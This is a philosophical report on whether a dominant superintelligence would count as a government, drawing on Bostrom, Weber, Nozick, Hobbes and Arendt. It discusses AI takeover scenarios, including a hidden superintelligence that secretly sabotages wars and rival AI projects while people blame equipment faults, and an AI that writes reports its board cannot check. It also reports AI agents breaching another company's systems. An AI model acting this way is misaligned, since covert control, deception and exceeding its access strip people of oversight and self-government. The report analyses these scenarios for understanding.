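# Would the Dominance of a Superintelligence Be a Form of Government?

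## The question and four test cases

A superintelligence is an artificial system far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every intellectual task. The comparison with institutions matters because a machine that outthought every individual might still lose to an army or a large company, which can do things no single person can. A system that outperformed institutions too might become dominant, meaning that it could get its way against any resistance people and institutions could offer. No existing AI system is dominant in this sense. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that when one company's AI agents breached another company's systems that summer, people halted the breach, though this does not guarantee that people could stop more capable agents.

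Whether dominance of this kind would be a form of government is an open question, because a superintelligence could decide what happens on Earth without holding any office, claiming any right or giving any order. A president holds an office, claims a right to it and signs orders that thousands of people carry out. These three nearly always come together, so people seldom need to settle which of them makes the president a ruler. But if a machine quietly disabled every missile on the eve of a war, it would decide a matter that states regard as their own without giving anyone an instruction.

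Writers on AI often move directly from dominance to the language of government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* sets out an argument that the first project to build artificial general intelligence could become a de facto world government. On this argument, the project's board would by default have the last word over what its systems do and over any systems they build, and a large enough burst of self-improvement would soon turn these systems into superintelligence. The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* predicts "a de facto global dictatorship" because whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opposition. Political terms seem natural in both scenarios because people control the superintelligence. But the ability to defeat all opposition is not enough to make someone a government, and political terms are harder still to apply when the superintelligence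 itself is the dominant party.

### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual name for a world with one dominant power, "singleton", which in set theory means a set with a single member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". By definition, this agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, which he says include taxation and the allocation of territory.

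Bostrom gives four deliberately varied examples of possible singletons: a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans, and a moral code that enforces itself. The code requires its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted it and can monitor one another well enough, holdouts do better by joining, and adoption may become universal. If the code is also detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does, the code and its followers together form an "agency" in Bostrom's broad sense, although no one is in charge.

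Bostrom remarks that the machine version might make itself "virtually undetectable" in people's daily dealings, acting only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". It might guarantee security, for instance, or carry out other "minimal governmental tasks". The word "governmental" suggests that he saw something of government even in a power people would hardly notice, though he does not argue the point.

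Bostrom calls a world government only one type of singleton among many, because singletons share a capacity rather than a set of institutions. They can all solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a destructive rush to colonise space, that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. A parliament with a world police force could provide this capacity, and so could a shared morality. Some world governments would not be singletons. For example, a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within its reach, because it would then have rivals at its own level.

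Bostrom defines a singleton by its ability to prevent threats and exert control. This matters here because government, on most understandings, is something a body does, and a singleton might never use its abilities. It could, for example, be able to tax the whole world and never do so.

### Power, government, state and authority

Power over someone is the ability to change that person's prospects, options, beliefs or desires. A landlord who decides whether to renew a lease has it over a tenant. Dominance is an extreme case, in which resistance cannot succeed. An adult minding a room of toddlers can carry any of them out of the door whatever they all do, and this remains true while the adult sits in a corner and reads. Dominance therefore leaves open both how the stronger party behaves and whether it has any right to. (Domination, a term from republican political theory, is a separate notion: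 a person suffers it when someone else has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, used or not.)

The philosopher Seth Lazar defines governing broadly as settling on, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the constitutive norms of an institution or community. The board of a housing cooperative governs in this sense when it sets quiet hours and fines tenants who break them. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) uses "governance" more broadly still, to include the actions of states, the norms that firms and campaigning organisations produce, and "the many kinds of global power that shape outcomes". That breadth suits a policy paper that aims to leave out nothing relevant, but it would make any large-scale use of dominance part of governance almost by definition. It would also leave no way to distinguish a ruler from a power that merely obstructs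 everyone.

"State" is a narrower term than "governing body". Max Weber defines a state as the body that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force in a territory. If the drummer refuses to move out, the cooperative's board has to go to a state court, which sends bailiffs. In everyday speech, "the government" often means the people who run a state at the moment. An election can replace them while the state continues. A sovereign holds supreme authority in a territory and answers to no higher authority there. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on legal personality for machines, raises the possibility that the human legal order might not "remain sovereign" in the face of superintelligence. This worry could be about power or about authority, since a legal order might lose every contest of strength and still have the only claim to make law.

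Authority can be de facto or legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes a de facto authority as a body that keeps public order and whose rules people generally obey, because many of them, or an important group such as officials, think it has the right to rule. A man in a reflective vest who directs traffic around an accident has something like this on a small scale. Drivers stop because they think he is entitled to stop them, and traffic flows equally well if they are wrong. A legitimate authority actually has the right to rule. For example, a manager has a limited right to tell an employee which job to do first. The employee should comply even if another order of work would be slightly more efficient, but the manager has no authority to assign dangerous or immoral jobs. Social scientists who follow Weber often use "legitimate" for a body that people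 accept, which political philosophers would call a de facto authority.

What the right consists of is itself in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three versions:

- A liberty to rule: the body is justified in issuing directives and enforcing them, but nobody need have a duty to comply.
- A power to impose duties: when the body sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to keep to it and a further duty not to obstruct its enforcement. Some philosophers keep only the duty not to obstruct.
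- A right to rule in the full sense: the body has both of the above, and its subjects owe their duties to it as something it can claim from them.

All three concern directives, which are reasons to act. A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something, and most accounts of political authority leave out that kind of expertise. A machine that did nothing but give excellent advice would have the same kind of authority as a doctor, at least at first.

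### Whether it governs and whether it may

Whether a superintelligence would govern is a descriptive question, and whether it would have the right to govern is a normative one. The answers can differ. A tyrant who makes laws, collects taxes and jails his critics governs, though under most theories of legitimacy he has no right to. A lawful cabinet that an invader has driven abroad may have the right to govern but no means of doing so. Showing that a superintelligence would lack legitimacy therefore would not show that it would not be a government, and showing that it would have total control would not show that anyone ought to obey it.

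Even a widely hated human tyrant needs soldiers, clerks and jailers, and some of them usually have to believe in his right to command. Their belief is often enough to make him a de facto authority. A superintelligence that used machines as police could keep order and secure obedience even if no one believed it had any right to rule. The standard definition of de facto authority would then not cover it, although it would do much of what a tyrant does.

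### The four cases

The following four thought experiments were devised for this report. In each, a superintelligence is dominant, so no person, state or rival machine could stop it. The cases differ in what it does with its dominance.

The *open ruler* publishes rules, collects taxes, judges disputes and punishes those who disobey. Everyone knows that it exists and where to look up its laws. The case leaves open whether it is kind or cruel and whether anyone agreed to its rule.

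The *hidden guardian* secretly blocks wars and prevents anyone from building a rival, but otherwise leaves people alone. When a launch order fails to arrive or a laboratory's most ambitious model never finishes training, the engineers blame a fault. Parliaments keep legislating, believing that nothing stands above them. This case is close to Bostrom's undetectable machine, but the guardian has only two tasks.

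Nearly everyone, including ministers, consults the *universal adviser* about illnesses, jobs and how to vote. It also designs the menus, forms and default settings through which people make their choices. It could overpower anyone, but it never uses force or gives orders, and nobody has to follow its recommendations. Its influence shows only in the pattern of what people decide.

The *indifferent power* wants land, energy and materials for its own purposes. When people are in the way, it moves them, as people move wildlife from the route of a new road, and after that it takes no interest in how they live. It gives them no rules, and if they come back, it moves them again.

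Human governments combine features that these cases separate. The guardian has force without published rules, the adviser has influence without force, and the indifferent power controls where people can be without caring what they do there. Bostrom's concept doesn't distinguish the cases, because all four superintelligences have the abilities he lists. Only the adviser is open to doubt, since one could say that its clients still make the decisions.

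### What depends on the answer

Most obviously, whether a superintelligence's dominance is government matters for whether people have a duty to obey it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes and Hume held that a state generally has legitimate authority if it keeps the peace and benefits the public well enough. Most theorists require more. An open ruler that ended war and poverty would meet Hobbes and Hume's standard. The hidden guardian might also keep the peace, but it gives no commands, so no one could obey it. People could owe it at most a duty not to interfere, and it is far from clear that an engineer who discovered the guardian would do wrong by exposing it.

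Resistance also changes character. Against a government it is rebellion, and the rebel has to explain why the usual duties have lapsed. Locke offered one such explanation when he wrote that consent cannot empower an authority to "destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects. Against a power that is not a government, there is no allegiance to cancel, and resistance is closer to fighting off a burglar. Even if resistance could not succeed, a right to resist would bear on whether people who helped the machine did wrong, and on whether the machine wronged those it punished for trying. People would also have few alternatives to resistance. Bostrom points out that when a single state goes bad, its people may emigrate, other states may invade, and a better-run neighbour may inspire reform, but that none of these remedies would be available under a bad singleton.

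We also need standards for judging the power, and some of these apply only to something that governs. It makes sense to criticize a government, but not a burglar, for failing to publish its rules in advance. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, proposes six standards for very capable artificial rulers: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (openness to correction), non-domination, subsidiarity (leaving decisions at the lowest level that can handle them) and institutional resilience. Rost also argues that theories of governance presuppose a rough equality of mind between rulers and ruled, so some familiar standards may not carry over to such rulers. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that if AI agents adapted rules in real time, the rules would lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and would be an exercise of arbitrary power instead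 of law. On that view, a superintelligence could fail a standard so badly that it would not count as a lawgiver.

Of these stakes, responsibility is the one that already arises with today's AI agents. In the breach that people halted in 2026, agents under evaluation at the AI developer OpenAI got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps, according to the panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling such agents "rogue" or "autonomous" because the words draw investigators away from the design environment and management's decisions. Both points can be true. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival developer Anthropic, also places much of the responsibility on developers. He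 writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they will hold it back. Calling a dominant superintelligence a government could repeat the problem on a much larger scale, because the people who built it could then blame it as the ruler.

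## Who would be ruling: the system, its makers, or no one

A government needs someone or something that governs. When a speed camera fines a driver, the highway authority is governing, not the camera, because the authority chose the limit, bought the camera and can take it down. If a superintelligence chose the limit, built the cameras and could stop anyone from removing them, the highway authority would no longer be the obvious ruler. The ruler might be the machine, or the people who built it and still gave it orders. There might also be no ruler, if what happened to drivers was the sum of many choices that nobody had coordinated.

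### When a machine itself holds power

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) gives a rough test for whether one party has power over another. A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, A could do otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls A. A system that decides who gets a loan substantially affects applicants. A speed camera also substantially affects drivers, but it can only apply the threshold someone gave it, and its owner controls it. Lazar contrasts systems like the camera, which may be only tools, with systems that learn their own programming and work too fast and on too large a scale for their designers to control.

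He does not explain what "could do otherwise" means for a machine. On a modest reading, a system could do otherwise if several courses of action are open to it and it chooses among them based on its goals and its picture of the situation. A chess program does this, unlike a speed camera, and a superintelligence would do it constantly. The phrase can hardly require freedom from cause and effect, since people may not have that either.

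Consciousness is not part of the test. Lazar reasons that if a change would count as an exercise of power when a person brought it about, it looks like one when an automated system does. An applicant who is refused a loan goes without the money whether or not the lender felt anything. Moral responsibility is a separate question, because it depends on whether it makes sense to blame the decision-maker. A king who has lost his mind can still have people executed as long as his guards obey him, though few would hold him fully responsible.

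A system can also hold power while serving as someone else's tool. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar illustrates this with the training of chatbots. One copy of a model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and another copy ranks the answers against a list of written principles, which the developer Anthropic calls a constitution. Further training steers the model towards the kind of answer that ranked higher. The first constitution for Anthropic's model Claude combined parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with Apple's terms of service and instructions to take a non-Western perspective. Some principles overlapped, others conflicted, and the constitution did not rank them by importance, so the model itself largely determined what they meant in a given case. When the model refuses a user's request for bomb-making instructions, the company and the model have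 both taken an option away from that user, the company by choosing the principles and the model by applying them. Lazar concludes that such models govern their users, within boundaries that the company sets.

This seems to clash with Lazar's own requirement that a power-holder be free of another agent's effective control. The two are compatible if different agents can control different decisions. The owner of a bar decides that the staff may turn away drunk customers, and the barman decides who is drunk. Both have power over the customer. But the barman's share is small, and so is a chatbot's as long as its developer can retrain it. Lazar measures power by its degree (how strongly it affects someone), its scope (how much of the person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people one holder affects). A dominant superintelligence could score high on all three, so the chatbot is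 a weak precedent for it even if the principle is the same.

Lazar sometimes asks whether designers have effective control of a system, and sometimes whether they could have foreseen and controlled its decisions. These two tests can give different answers. The builders of a chess program cannot foresee its moves, but they can switch it off. Rulers have always worked through people whose decisions they could not predict. A foreign minister, for example, does not know what an ambassador will say but can recall her. Effective control is therefore the better guide to who is ruling.

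*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes certain advanced AI systems as already "de facto centers of power" because they shape information and coordinate behaviour on a large scale. These effects are substantial, but they do not establish that the systems are independent, since a press baron's printing works also shapes information on a large scale while the baron holds the power.

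### Three ways of setting up the machine

Suppose first that a superintelligence does whatever its developer's board orders. Although the machine affects nearly everyone and chooses its own methods, the board rules, using it as an army and civil service. The machine is not dominant in its own right, since the board could tell it to stop.

Forethought's argument for a de facto world government depends on an arrangement like this and on alignment being achievable, meaning that developers can get a system to pursue the aims they choose. The board would then also have the last word where the system's constitution is unclear or needs changing. If the burst of self-improvement was large enough and nobody quickly checked the project, it would gain enough of a lead to dominate the world completely. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and sabotage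 rival projects. The project would also decide whether to hand power back, for instance by releasing its models to everyone.

Forethought itself identifies ways this could fail. No one knows how fast, sustained or concentrated such a burst of progress would be, and a project that depended on outside suppliers would have less of a lead. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its home state starts with far more hard power and can monitor or seize the company. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold components for making chips, until the leading project shared its model. Those threats would be less effective against a coalition of governments that included the whole chip supply chain. The board of a private project might not stay in charge either, since its chief executive might outwit it, collude with it or ignore it.

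Domination also differs from government. Nearly everything on Forethought's list of what the project could do is a way of overpowering or obstructing others, and the list includes no laws, courts or taxes. If a project disarmed every army and then withdrew, it would have established that it was the strongest, but it would not have set any rules for people to live by.

The board may also have less control than one would expect from its orders. A superintelligence could make millions of decisions between two board meetings, and it would probably also write the reports that told the directors about them. If the directors could not check those reports, they could not overrule decisions the reports left out. On Lazar's test, the board has power over the questions it actually settles, and the system may have power over the rest, as a vizier does when the sultan signs whatever he is given.

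Suppose the system follows a written constitution instead of the board's orders, and interprets the text itself. Who rules then depends on whether anyone can overrule its interpretation. If its makers can amend the constitution and be sure that the new version takes effect, they share power with the system as a legislature shares it with a supreme court. But the constitution presumably has a clause on amendments, and if the system interprets that clause too, it decides which amendments are valid. Its makers would then control it only as long as its reading of the constitution allowed them to. The system would hold the power even if it followed every clause in good faith. Forethought's board avoids this problem by keeping the final decision on unclear passages, which makes the constitution a standing order from the board again.

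If no one can correct the system, no other agent effectively controls it, and whether it holds power depends on whether it could do otherwise. A minefield whose maps are lost kills people and is beyond everyone's control, but it rules no one because, unlike a superintelligence, it could not do otherwise. If the superintelligence carried out its makers' plan for centuries after their deaths, it alone would decide what the plan required in circumstances they never imagined. This weakens the argument that they would rule through it as the founder of a charity can bind its trustees, because the founder's wishes bind the trustees only because living courts enforce them.

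List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares the makers of an autonomous system to parents, who do much to shape their daughter but are not the ones acting when she acts as an adult. The makers might still deserve blame, since List holds people responsible for what an AI system does to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. Engineers who let a machine escape all correction could therefore be to blame for creating a bad ruler without being rulers themselves, because they would have no more say in its rule than anyone else.

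### Rulers that are not human beings

The idea of a non-human ruler is older than computers. Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man whose soul is sovereignty and whose joints are magistrates. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), he explains how such a thing can act. An "actor" speaks or acts on behalf of an "author", who owns what the actor does. An envoy who signs a treaty within his commission binds his king as if the king had signed. A multitude becomes one person when every member authorises the same representative, which may be a man or an assembly. Its unity comes from the representative, because the people remain many.

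Hobbes allows that an overseer can represent a bridge or a hospital, but says that inanimate things cannot be authors, because they cannot give anyone authority. That would prevent a machine from being one of the people who set up a state, but not obviously from being the sovereign, who is a representative and acts on authority given by others. Nearly all the representatives in the chapter are human, though Hobbes also mentions the Holy Ghost. He also sets a demanding requirement, that every member of the multitude consent. A superintelligence that nobody had authorised could overpower a multitude without making it one person.

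List's theory of group agency, developed with Philip Pettit, does not require authorisation. On this view, an agent represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with its representations. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets these conditions. List argues that firms and states can meet them too. Economists explain firms as seekers of profit, and students of international relations model the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as strategic players. If the best explanation of an organisation's behaviour has to treat it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to think it is one. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street at a given moment do not meet this test, because treating them as a single agent explains nothing.

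List even calls group agents a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social "hardware". Not everyone accepts that such agents exist. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on Michael Tomasello's research, of how individuals synchronise their intentions. If "what a state wants" is only shorthand for what coordinated people want, the state is no precedent for a non-human ruler. A superintelligence could still meet List's conditions, because its agency would not have to be built from that of other agents.

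Even people who accept that groups can be agents may object that states consist of human beings and machines do not. Hobbes called the state an artificial man and said that man was both its maker and its material. List concedes that people make up a group agent but typically only cause an AI system to exist and operate. A machine could change its policy without any change in what people think, whereas a cabinet's policy can change only if its members think or act differently.

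The rulers and the ruled can be different people, so a government composed of people doesn't necessarily belong to the people it governs, even if it might seem to. A colonial administration, for example, can consist entirely of foreigners and still govern the colony.

A better reason is that human officials can refuse orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that soldiers and police can question orders or let a government fall. This dependence helps to explain why even cruel governments have had to stay within some limits, and a machine with machine police would not have it. But this difference affects how dangerous a government is more than whether it is one. If a tax office replaced its clerks one at a time with software and kept the same rates, forms and fines, it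 would be strange to say that taxpayers ceased to be governed when the last clerk retired. The example leaves human legislators in place, so it shows only that a government's staff need not be human. The claim that the lawmaker must be human needs a separate argument, and neither List's conditions nor Lazar's test supplies one.

### Power that no one holds

In 1987 the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet the law held no individual adequately responsible. List uses the case, which he takes from Pettit, to argue that companies should be held responsible as agents in their own right. The case also shows that "nobody decided" can mean that an organisation decided but no individual did. Sometimes there is no decision at any level, and then it is less clear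 that anything is ruling.

In an essay in The New York Review of Books after the student revolts of 1968, Hannah Arendt wrote of bureaucracy that "the rule by Nobody is not no-rule". She argued that a fully developed bureaucracy leaves no one to argue with or bring a grievance to, and that where everyone is equally powerless the result is "a tyranny without a tyrant". According to a 1984 article in Partisan Review, she contrasted this rule of nobody with oligarchy, the rule of a few, and autocracy, the rule of one. First Things' *Tyranny of Nobody* quotes her further complaint that it is "impossible to localize responsibility and to identify the enemy".

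Arendt's claim is plausible when a ministry refuses someone a visa under a rule that neither the clerk nor the supervisor can change and that no one remembers writing. The applicant is certainly ruled by someone or something, because the rule applies to her and the ministry will enforce it, but no person will answer for it. List might add that the ministry could itself be an agent, in which case Arendt's Nobody is an organisation.

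*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which even that answer might not apply. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states now serve human wants fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems did most of the work, every state could become like these oil states, funded by taxes on AI profits and policed by machines.

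Competition would push in this direction. Firms that insisted on human managers would lose business to firms that did not, and states that kept people in charge of defence would fear falling behind their rivals. Losses of human control in one area would also spread to others. Companies could spend their profits from replacing workers on lobbying for laws that let them replace more, and people who came to live on state payments would lose the influence that taxpayers have over a state that needs their money. People might still vote and ministers might still sign bills, while AI systems made the real decisions in ways that neither could follow. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this needs no scheme or power grab by AI, since each system could be doing exactly what its operator asked.

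Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in this story runs only one way. Human societies react to what they expect, as depositors do when a rumour starts a run on a sound bank, and people who expected to lose their influence might organise against AI long before the loss was complete. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that AI-run security forces could head off protest. This argument is stronger for the late stages than for the early ones, when states still need their citizens. Jedlička's criticism therefore makes a smooth drift seem less likely. It also suggests that the question of who rules might have a definite answer, because a political fight over AI could leave identifiable winners in charge.

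Lazar's approach implies that the drift, if it did run its course, would not itself be a ruler. He grants that people can sensibly speak of social structures as having power, but he reserves the term for agents because other concepts can describe the unequal effects of structures, while no other concept can describe one agent's hold over another. A drift has enormous effects and no one controls it, but it makes no choices. Similarly, a collapse in the price of coal can empty a mining town without governing it. Lazar's definition of governing also begins with settling on norms, which a drift does not do. Hobbes similarly thought that an assembly in which any member could veto all the others would, in the most serious cases, be "a mute person", unfit to govern a multitude.

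Government without a ruler still seems possible. Under Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, people would apply shared norms to one another with no one in charge, and Arendt's bureaucracy applies rules that perhaps no living person chose. Both have norms and someone or something to enforce them. A drift has no norms or enforcers of its own, but the institutions it affects would have both. In the last stage of gradual disempowerment, a citizen would still receive tax bills and court summonses, so she would be living under a government even though no one would be deciding where it was heading.

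The superintelligence passes Lazar's test for holding power in all four test cases, because it substantially affects people, could act otherwise and is under no one's control. None of the four is a case of rule by no one, although people under the hidden guardian would blame faulty equipment and the universal adviser's clients would believe they were deciding for themselves. The indifferent power passes as easily as the open ruler, so the test can identify who holds power but not which of the four governs.

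## Effective control and the monopoly of force

A simple way to tell who governs a place is to ask who controls it. When rebels take a capital, diplomats watch who holds the airport, the ministries and the barracks, and call the winners the government once nobody is fighting them. The writers and lawyers who use control as their test have nearly always added something to it, such as a public claim or a working administration. If control alone were enough, a dominant superintelligence would govern the Earth automatically, because it could take and hold any place on it. This assumes that "control" means being able to decide what happens somewhere, whether or not one actually decides it.

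### Weber's definition

Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, argued that no one can define a state by its aims, because political bodies have taken on almost every task at some time and no task has always belonged to them alone. He therefore defined the state by the means peculiar to it, physical force. This counts against Bostrom's suggestion that an undetectable machine would perform "governmental tasks" if it guaranteed security, since private guards and mountain ranges also make people more secure without being governments.

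Weber defines the state as a "human community" that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate force in a territory, and that community includes both the rulers and the ruled. A superintelligence could therefore govern by leading a state without being one itself. A superintelligence that ruled openly might form such a state together with its subjects.

Territory distinguishes states from organizations whose rules apply to members wherever they are. Canon law binds Catholics in every country, whereas a Peruvian speed limit binds anyone who drives in Peru. A worldwide ruler's territory would have no borders, which is unusual but still fits the definition. The indifferent power also controls land, more completely than most states do, but its control is like that of a farmer keeping deer out of a field, who does not govern the deer.

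The claim to a monopoly on legitimate force is a harder condition for a superintelligence to meet. Weber explains that other people and institutions have a right to use force only as far as the state permits. A bouncer may push a drunk out of a bar because the law lets him, and the police can arrest him if he goes too far. A body that claims this monopoly presents itself as the source of that permission. It can make the claim without succeeding, as a deposed president does when he issues decrees from abroad.

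A power can also have force without making a claim, and it then fails Weber's test however strong it is. Imagine a submarine that lies unseen off an island and could destroy the island's army in an afternoon. The island's police do not need the captain's permission to make arrests, and the islanders would break no rule of his by raising a militia. The island's own state is still the only one there. This would be true even if the captain secretly jammed the island's missiles, which is roughly what the hidden guardian does to the whole world.

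Actions can express claims. A man who puts a visible padlock on a shed shows his neighbours that he considers it his. But even if the guardian treats decisions about war as its own by blocking every war, it does not address that claim to anyone, because it makes sure that people mistake its actions for equipment faults.

Weber counted force as legitimate if people consider it so, and he named three reasons they might: long custom, devotion to a leader's extraordinary gifts (charisma), and belief in properly made rules and in the competence of officials under them. The open ruler could appeal to its published rules from the first day, and some people would probably also revere it for its gifts.

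Weber's definition, like the standard definition of de facto authority, excludes a ruler that acts openly and that everyone obeys if nobody thinks it has any right to rule. This seems to be a weakness, because the ruler's subjects would still have laws, courts and taxes. Weber framed the definition for rulers who needed a human staff and had to keep its loyalty with pay and honours.

The universal adviser fails Weber's test because it leaves existing states with their claim to a monopoly of force. Never using force would not by itself disqualify it. Weber thought that force was specific to the state but was not its normal means, and a state that went a year without an arrest would still be a state.

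### Nozick's protective agencies

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) tried to show that a state could arise without anyone claiming a special right to rule. He was answering individualist anarchists, who regard every state as inherently immoral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the economist Murray Rothbard, their major champion, helped prompt Nozick to take up the project.

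Nozick starts from a condition without government, in which people may defend their own rights and punish those who violate them. Doing this alone is difficult and dangerous, so they hire protective agencies to investigate complaints and enforce verdicts. When two agencies disagree about a case, they may fight. If one keeps winning, it takes over the other's clients. If each wins near its own base, clients move or switch, and each agency ends up with its own district. If neither can win, they agree to send such cases to a common court and become parts of one system. Nearly everyone in an area therefore ends up under a single system of enforcement. Protection differs from most goods in this respect because its value to clients depends on whether their agency can defeat its rivals.

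The dominant agency seems to fall short of being a state in two ways. It protects only people who pay, and some people, whom Nozick calls independents, refuse to join and continue to punish wrongs themselves. Suppose an independent believes that a client stole his horse, holds his own trial, and comes to whip the client. Nozick argues that anyone may resist being punished under a procedure that is not known to be reliable and fair, and that a client may have the agency resist for him. The agency therefore prohibits independents from using such procedures on its clients, and punishes those who do.

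The agency grants that everyone has the same right to judge other people's procedures. But when judgments conflict, only the agency can act on its own judgment, because it is the strongest. Nozick calls this a de facto monopoly because it does not rest on any exclusive right. He calls a body an ultraminimal state if it monopolises force in this way, except for immediate self-defence, but protects only its customers.

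The prohibition leaves independents exposed, because they can no longer credibly threaten a client who robs them. It also restrains those who might have punished only the guilty. Nozick holds that people who ban a risky activity for their own safety must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. For example, if we forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, we owe him help with taxi fares, minus what he would have spent on running a car. The cheapest way to compensate independents is to protect them against the agency's clients, at a reduced price if they cannot afford the full one. Once the agency does this, Nozick considers it a minimal state.

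The agency would still fail Weber's test, because it claims no right that others lack. Nozick at first required something like such a claim, proposing that a state must announce that it will do its best to punish everyone it finds using force without its permission. He later weakened this condition, requiring only that the agency be the territory's sole effective judge of when violence is permissible. He sometimes calls an agency that meets the weaker condition "a statelike entity" as a reminder of the change.

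Nozick may seem to have changed the definition so that his own candidate would qualify. He replies that the usual definitions were not devised for cases as complicated as his, and that the agency has nearly all the other features anthropologists look for in a state, such as lasting institutions and full-time staff who judge and punish. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on how much else the agency has in common with a state.

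The hidden guardian might seem to meet the weaker condition, since it too enforces its judgment without claiming a right to. Its likeness to the agency is clearest if we treat countries as the independents. Countries sometimes go to war to enforce what they believe are their rights, and war is a very unreliable way to find out who is right. The guardian blocks these wars, much as the agency stops independents from enforcing their rights by unreliable procedures.

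Nozick's protective agency became dominant because people hired it, and he limits his conclusion to territories where almost everyone is a client. The guardian, however, has no clients, and nobody authorised it to act on their behalf.

The guardian's monopoly is also much narrower than the agency's. It decides whether armies may fight, but not whether a police officer may use a baton or a householder may tackle a burglar. The guardian does not authorise violence merely by failing to stop it, any more than a judo champion authorises a fight in the park by walking past when she could easily break it up. The agency, by contrast, reviews how other people punish its clients and acts against those whose methods it rejects.

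The guardian does better on compensation, because stopping every country from starting a war also protects each one from invasion. But suppose a country lost a province to its neighbour the year before the guardian arrived. It can no longer fight to get the province back, and the guardian offers no court to hear its claim. Nozick's principle seems to require some remedy, and it is hard to see how a guardian could provide one and stay hidden.

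Nozick would also object to the guardian's ban on rivals. He denies that a dominant agency may stop people from joining or strengthening a competitor merely because the competitor might become dangerous. Similarly, a country may strike first at a neighbour that is about to attack, but not at one that is only growing stronger, even if the chance of harm is the same. The difference, for Nozick, is that the growing neighbour would still have to make a further, wrong decision before doing any harm. If the neighbour were instead spinning a roulette wheel with a one-in-forty chance of causing the damage of war, the country could act in self-defence, because the damage could follow without any further decision.

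A laboratory about to switch on a rival superintelligence falls between these cases. Switching it on looks like spinning the wheel, because the engineers may have nothing left to decide once the machine is running. But the machine would make its own decisions, and they might be good ones. In any case, Nozick's principle bears on whether the guardian may block the laboratory, and a state can suppress competitors without having any right to do so.

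Nozick's story is what he calls an invisible-hand explanation, in which something that looks designed arises without anyone intending it. He contrasts this with a "hidden-hand explanation", which traces apparently unconnected events to somebody's design. The guardian's faults and failed launches would need a hidden-hand explanation, whereas the agency's clients know whom they have hired, and independents can find out what it forbids. The guardian lacks the judges, punishments and known prohibitions that make Nozick's agency resemble a state even though he drops the claim to an exclusive right.

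### The Tinoco arbitration

International lawyers have decided cases of this sort, because foreigners sign contracts with whoever is in charge of a country and later want to know whether the contracts are still valid. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the armed forces to overthrow President Alfredo González, whom he accused of seeking re-election in violation of the constitution. Tinoco won an election by about 61,000 votes to 259, introduced a new constitution and governed until August 1919, when he resigned and left for Europe.

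The government that followed passed a law in 1920 annulling Tinoco's contracts. This affected two British companies: the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in banknotes issued by his government, and the Central Costa Rica Petroleum Company, which held an oil concession from it. Britain took up their claims, and the two countries agreed to let William Howard Taft, Chief Justice of the United States, decide the dispute.

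Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's regime had never been a government under international law, even a de facto one. Taft disagreed in his award, *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923). He found that for two years the courts had sat, Congress had legislated and no other government had asserted power in the country. He asked whether the regime had "really established itself", so that everyone within its influence recognised its control and no opposing force claimed to be the government. He also asked whether it was doing what governments usually do. The hidden guardian would meet none of these conditions, since people don't know that it controls anything, and parliaments and cabinets carry on governing.

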